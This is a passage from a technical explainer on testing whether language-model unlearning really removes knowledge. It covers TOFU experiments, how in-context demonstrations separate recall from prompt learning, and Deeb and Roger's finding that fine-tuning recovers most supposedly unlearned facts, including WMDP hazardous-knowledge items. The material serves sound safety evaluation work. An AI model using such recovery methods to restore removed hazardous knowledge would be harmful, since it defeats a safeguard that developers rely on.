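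Peng and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, whom no model could have learned about in its original training. They took versions of Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B that had been fine-tuned on the authors' profiles, and used six methods to make them forget 5% of the questions and answers. They then asked about the forgotten material twice, first with no added information and then with a passage containing the answer. Another language model graded the responses from 0 to 1.

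All six methods damaged Gemma's ability to use the passage, lowering its score by 15.5% to 100%. In one case, the passage said that an author grew up in Karachi. A model unlearned with NPO replied that she grew up in Tokyo, and one unlearned with RMU produced meaningless fragments.

Peng and colleagues traced the damage to how unlearning is usually set up. Training punishes the model for producing the forgotten answer, and keeps its behaviour steady only on other subjects. Nothing tells it that the answer is acceptable when the user has just supplied it. They therefore added a third term to the training objective:

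*λ* × KL(*p*(· | question, passage) in the model being trained ‖ *p*(· | question, passage) in the original model)

KL is a divergence like the one in LLMU's training objective. The new term, weighted by *λ*, pushes the model to respond as the original model would whenever the passage is present. The table shows the average grades for three of the methods.

| Model and method | Question alone | Answer supplied | Answer supplied, with the added term |
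|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The added term made almost no difference to RMU's forgetting, and both RMU models still scored only 0.01 when given the question alone. A developer can therefore make a model forget an answer without making it unable to read that answer in a prompt. The term weakened NPO's forgetting slightly, raising scores on the question alone from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. The experiments used small models and mostly short passages, and the benefit shrank when the researchers surrounded the answer with irrelevant or contradictory text.

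Whether the damage counts as a fault depends on the subject. Peng and colleagues were thinking of copyrighted books and personal records, which a user may be entitled to paste into a prompt and ask about. For hazardous biology, *Deep Ignorance* treats the same inability as an extra layer of protection.

A model that can't report an answer printed in its prompt seriously complicates a demonstration test, because hints and demonstrations then have little chance of getting that answer from its weights. RMU scored zero even when the prompt supplied the answer, so a score of zero with five demonstrations is not good evidence that the weights have lost the answer.

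Harmless questions may not expose the problem. Of the three methods in the table, RMU left Gemma with the highest score on material outside the forget set, so the model would have seemed normal on other subjects. Demonstrations from an unrelated subject may not help either, because the test question itself can trigger the interference. A more direct check is to give the model the answers to a few of the forgotten questions and see whether it can repeat them. If it can't, a low score in the demonstration test should count as inconclusive. If it can, the model can read about the subject, and a low score is somewhat better evidence that the knowledge is gone.

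## Experiments that separate recall from learning in the prompt

When correct answers return after a few demonstrations, they may come from the model's weights, the prompt, or both. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing the labels in the demonstrations, switching off parts of the model, and testing on facts that the demonstrations can't reveal. They can then use a control model to estimate roughly how much of a rise in accuracy comes from recall.

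### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues, who defined task recognition and task learning, measured them with three versions of the same classification prompt:

- With correct labels, a friendly film review is marked "positive". The model can both recognize the task and learn from the pairs.
- With random labels, each review gets "positive" or "negative" by chance. The pairing carries no information, so a model that still classifies new reviews correctly is relying on its training.
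- With abstract labels, numbers, letters or symbols replace the words, and the prompt doesn't describe the task. The model has to work out from the examples which number goes with which kind of review. Even "0" turned out to lean negative, so the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers for every prompt.

The experiments used 16 datasets on sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

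With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples, and larger models or more examples improved accuracy little. With abstract labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. This suggests that recognition was complete within a few examples, while learning was still continuing at 32.

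This result doesn't directly apply to a test for forgotten facts. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes tasks a model solves by understanding a given passage, such as judging its sentiment, from those it solves by retrieving stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. Pan and colleagues tested only classification and left out multiple-choice datasets because abstract labels were hard to apply to them.

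The flat line also depends on stopping at 32 examples. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, predicted that random labels would eventually do harm, because a model given enough examples starts to fit the labels. When they tested more than 32 examples on models that accept longer prompts, error rates began to rise.

They showed the same change more clearly by giving GPT-4 examples of biased addition, in which the answers differ from the true sums. The table shows the share of answers that fit each rule, calculated from their error rates.

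| Examples | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With two examples of the biased rule, GPT-4 usually still gave the true sum, because it recognized the task as addition and recalled how to add. By eight examples, it had mostly switched to the rule in the prompt. True addition and the biased rule give different answers, so each answer shows whether it came from recall or learning. An ordinary demonstration test can't show this, because recall and learning both lead to the same correct answer.

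### Separate attention heads

Yang and colleagues looked for the two processes inside the model by scoring each attention head for both. Recognition heads push the model's internal activity toward the set of labels in use, regardless of which is correct, while learning heads push it toward the correct label and away from the others.

They then switched off the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B, with eight demonstrations in the prompt, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Without the learning heads, the model still usually gave a valid label but chose the wrong one more often. Accuracy fell by about 30%, while the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%.

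Changing the prompt gave matching results. Switching off the learning heads had little effect when the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts so that the model could not learn from them, and switching off the recognition heads had little effect when they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones.

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) found a similar division by copying internal activity from one prompt to another in nine models with up to 13 billion parameters. Copying it at one place carried over the type of task every time, while copying it at another carried over specific links between inputs and answers 62% of the time.

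The definitions of recognition heads and learning heads don't separate recall from learning in the prompt. On a four-option exam, the labels are A, B, C and D, so a recognition head helps the model answer with a letter, which is mostly a matter of format. Any head that favours the right letter over the wrong ones would count as a learning head, even if it does so by retrieving a fact from the weights. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the learning heads attended most to the question being asked, while the recognition heads attended to the labels in the demonstrations. The experiment separates identifying the possible answers from choosing the right one, which could itself involve recall.

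A smaller experiment comes closer to separating recall from learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the collection was small, the model memorized every chain and used the sequence it was given to identify which one it was seeing. When the collection was large, the model estimated the chain's probabilities from the sequence. The two strategies used different circuits, one that retrieved stored knowledge and one that learned from the prompt. Identifying a memorized chain takes a shorter sequence, but a model that relied on this strategy failed on chains outside its training set. Nobody has shown that chatbots separate recall from learning this clearly.

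### Two explanations of a rising curve

If recognition is complete after a few examples, a score that is still rising at 50 or 100 examples would seem to show that the model is learning from the prompt. That would undermine many-shot tests for suppressed knowledge, in which scores rise slowly.

However, the models in the label experiments had not been trained to avoid sentiment analysis. In Lin and Lee's theory, the weight a model gives to a known task after seeing examples is proportional to the weight it gave the task beforehand, and these starting weights are assumed to be comparable across tasks. Suppression breaks that assumption by making one task's starting weight tiny. Under Arora and colleagues' law, a suppressed model could need well over a hundred demonstrations to recognize a task that an ordinary model recognizes quickly, if each demonstration carried little evidence.

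Accuracy can also rise slowly as examples are added when no knowledge is suppressed, even if the examples can't teach the answers. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested models on the birth years of Nobel laureates. Each prompt listed other laureates' names and birth years, then gave the name being tested, without asking a question. Average accuracy on 900 laureates kept rising as the list grew toward 50 pairs. One laureate's birth year doesn't follow from another's, so most of that rise must come from better recall. Models that knew more of the answers needed fewer examples.

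The team then tested the model on facts it could not know. They gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 pairs in which 40 had been replaced with invented people. The model gave the invented birth years a probability close to zero, compared with an average of about 0.85 for real ones late in the list. The invented pairs hardly affected its predictions for the real people around them, while giving 40 real laureates the wrong birth years made its predictions much worse.

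Wu and colleagues class this as task learning, because the model has to infer from the pairs that the list is about birth years, and wrong pairs mislead it. But the years come from the model's weights. A result that depends on correct pairing can therefore still be recall, since the pairs may identify the task without supplying the answer.

A third possible reason for a rising curve is that a longer prompt is more likely to contain an example that closely resembles the test question, and the model can copy its answer. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) describes an experiment by Bertsch and colleagues in which most of the gain from many examples seemed to come from such copying. The experiment covered only classification, and its comparison may have been biased, but copying is easy to rule out by excluding near-duplicates of the test question from the prompt.

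The shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right. Four other measurements could help, and the table lists the result each explanation predicts for each.

| Measurement | Slow recognition of a suppressed task | Learning from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, control model without the knowledge | Little or no rise | A similar rise |
| Demonstrations from an unrelated subject | Score may still rise | Little or no rise |
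| Demonstrations of a slightly altered rule | Answers that fit the original rule appear first | Answers fit the altered rule |
| Steering the model toward the task | Fewer demonstrations needed | Little change |

For a skill, the altered rule is the most direct of these experiments, because answers that follow the original rule can't have come from the prompt. It works only if the tester can design a version of the task with different answers. For isolated facts, the control model and unrelated demonstrations are more practical. These predictions come from theory and from experiments mostly on models whose knowledge had not been suppressed, so it is safer to use more than one of these experiments.

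### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) dealt with the same problem in fine-tuning, where the risk of teaching the answers is greater. They retrained the model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it only on others that nobody could guess from them.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is gone, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the other year been correct. In symbols,

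*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the original weights and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that share as little information as possible, and have the model unlearn all of them.
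2. Split them at random into a training set *T* and a test set *V*.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on *T*.
4. Measure its accuracy on *V*.

Unlearning that hides facts probably hides those in *T* and *V* in the same way, so retraining on *T* may uncover both. If the facts in *V* have been removed, retraining on *T* can't restore them.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3 8B. They used three datasets of facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU (a general academic exam) divided into broad groups of subjects, and part of WMDP (an exam on hazardous knowledge). They also invented people with random birth years and taught these to the model before making it forget them. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for measurement, and they repeated it with a second split.

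They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, reversed training combined with ordinary training on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. Their measure of success was

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining / original model's accuracy on *V* after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets of pre-existing knowledge, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

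The formula does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on a four-option test, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by chance, a recovery rate of 36% (25/70). A recovery rate of 88% would mean 61.6% accuracy. Measuring both scores from the chance level instead of from zero puts the recovered share of the original knowledge at 81%.

RMU again left most of the invented birthdays recoverable, but recovery rates for the other two methods fell below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short round of fine-tuning are stored more shallowly and are easier to remove. If so, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from the original training.

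They also used the birthdays to check the central assumption. They took a model that had never seen any of these people and retrained it on *T*. Its best score on *V* was 31.2%, about 6 points above chance. Some of that gain may be luck, since this was the best of several training settings and the margin of error was about 5.5 points. The retraining evidently taught the model little or nothing about the test facts.

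Deeb and Roger built a harder case to test whether the method could uncover facts hidden one by one. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. The forgotten birthdays must still have been in the model, because the layers that had learned them were untouched. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method could still fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model.

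### Disjoint demonstrations

The same design works for prompts. The demonstrations take the place of *T*, the test questions take the place of *V*, and the weights stay fixed. To check that the demonstrations are disjoint, a tester can see whether they leave the control model's answers almost unchanged:

*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *x*) in the control model

As before, *c* is the demonstrations, *x* the question and *y* the correct answer. This is the same check that produced the 31.2% figure, except that it uses a prompt instead of retraining.

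Prompting is usually weaker than fine-tuning, so a low score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than it would be in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Demonstrations from the forgotten subject, the closest match to *T*, may also trigger the kind of interference seen with RMU, so a tester should also try demonstrations from an unrelated subject.

#### Correlated facts

Facts can be related in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose five demonstrations give the birth years of children in one school class, and all of them are 1965. A model whose training data never mentioned a sixth classmate will answer 1965 for that child and probably be right.

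Deeb and Roger ran into a subtler case, in which a few names in an early version of their birthday list appeared twice with different years. With that version, retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after every unlearning method. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. They had also kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, because some were near-copies and others relied on the same piece of information.

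Even questions about different people may share clues to their answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports an experiment with multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. Phi-1.5, the model tested, predates the dataset, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions substantially raised its accuracy on the others. The researchers attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. The dataset has ten questions per author, so some of the gain could also come from authors who appeared in both the training and test questions, unless the split kept them apart.

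Choosing demonstrations by how well they work creates another way for test answers to leak into the prompt. The same paper examines 100-token prompts that an automated search had tuned on a few WMDP questions. Such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode enough answers for the accuracy it achieved. The 1,500 bits are an upper limit, so the comparison doesn't show that these prompts contained answers. A tester can avoid the doubt by drawing demonstrations at random, without looking at the test answers, and by not keeping only the best-scoring draw.

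#### Skills

The design is much weaker for skills. Deeb and Roger say they could not use it to test whether a model had forgotten how to write code, because it is hard to find two sets of programming problems where learning one doesn't help with the other. They removed WMDP questions that asked, for example, what a piece of code would output, because these often share a template.

Solved examples can teach a skill, so these experiments need a control model, and the number of examples a model needs matters more than whether its score rises. If the unlearned model reaches 80% after four solved problems and the control is still at 30% after 64, the unlearned model probably had a head start. This shows that it kept something useful, but not necessarily the whole skill. It may have kept only some parts, which would make the rest quicker to learn.

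### Using a control model to estimate recall

In a hypothetical experiment, a tester gives an unlearned model and a control model the same four-option questions, first alone and then after the same demonstrations, which do not overlap with the questions.

| Model | No demonstrations | With demonstrations | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 30% | 58% | 28 points |
| Control | 27% | 35% | 8 points |

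The control has no knowledge to recall, so its 8 points must come from something else, such as the answer format or clues in the demonstrations. If the unlearned model benefited equally from these, the rest of its rise is recall:

(58 − 30) − (35 − 27) = 20 points

Those 20 points understate the number of facts the demonstrations restored, because the control would have got some of the same questions right. Suppose the unlearned model recalls a share *k* of the answers and does as well as the control on the rest. With demonstrations, 58 = 100*k* + 35(1 − *k*), which gives *k* = 35%. Without them, the same calculation gives 4%. If this assumption holds, the demonstrations restored about 31 of every 100 facts.

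Both estimates depend on several assumptions.

Subtracting the control's rise assumes that the control lacks the knowledge. If it has some, part of its rise is also recall, and the subtraction underestimates recall in the unlearned model. The ideal control is the same model retrained without the forget set, but as Shankar and colleagues note, this takes too much compute. A small model trained on filtered data is a practical substitute, provided the tester can also apply unlearning to a matching model trained on the full data.

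**The comparison assumes that the two models benefit equally from the prompt.** Unlearning can damage a model's ability to use information about the forgotten subject, as Peng and colleagues found. If learning from the prompt added only 2 points for the unlearned model but 8 for the control, recall would account for 26 points instead of 20. Differences in training can also matter. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) repeated the label experiments on saved versions of several models from different stages of training. Recognition and learning often moved in opposite directions between versions, so two models of the same size can respond differently to the same examples. Testing both models on harmless questions with a rule to learn would show whether they at least learn similarly in general.

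A clue that is useless to the control might still help the unlearned model retrieve knowledge it partly retains. The calculation counts the resulting answer as recall, although it came partly from the prompt, because it assumes that the effects of recall and learning from the prompt add up.

The 20-point difference is larger than chance variation. If the four scores were independent and each came from 100 questions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 18 points. With 1,000 questions each, it would be about 6.

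Repeating the test with examples of the same length but random content, such as ordinary chat about other matters, would make the estimate more useful. If these raised the unlearned model from 30% to 50% and the control from 27% to 30%, the rise credited to recall would be 17 points, only 3 fewer than with the real demonstrations. Most of the recovery would then need no relevant examples, which would make it harder to argue that the prompt taught the answers.

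The other is to correct for unanswered questions. Suppose the unlearned model gave a valid letter on only 72% of the questions without demonstrations and on all of them with demonstrations, while the control always answered. Scoring the unanswered 28% as random guesses adds 7 points to the unlearned model's baseline, raising it to 37%. Its gain from demonstrations shrinks from 28 points to 21, and the part credited to recall falls from 20 points to 13.
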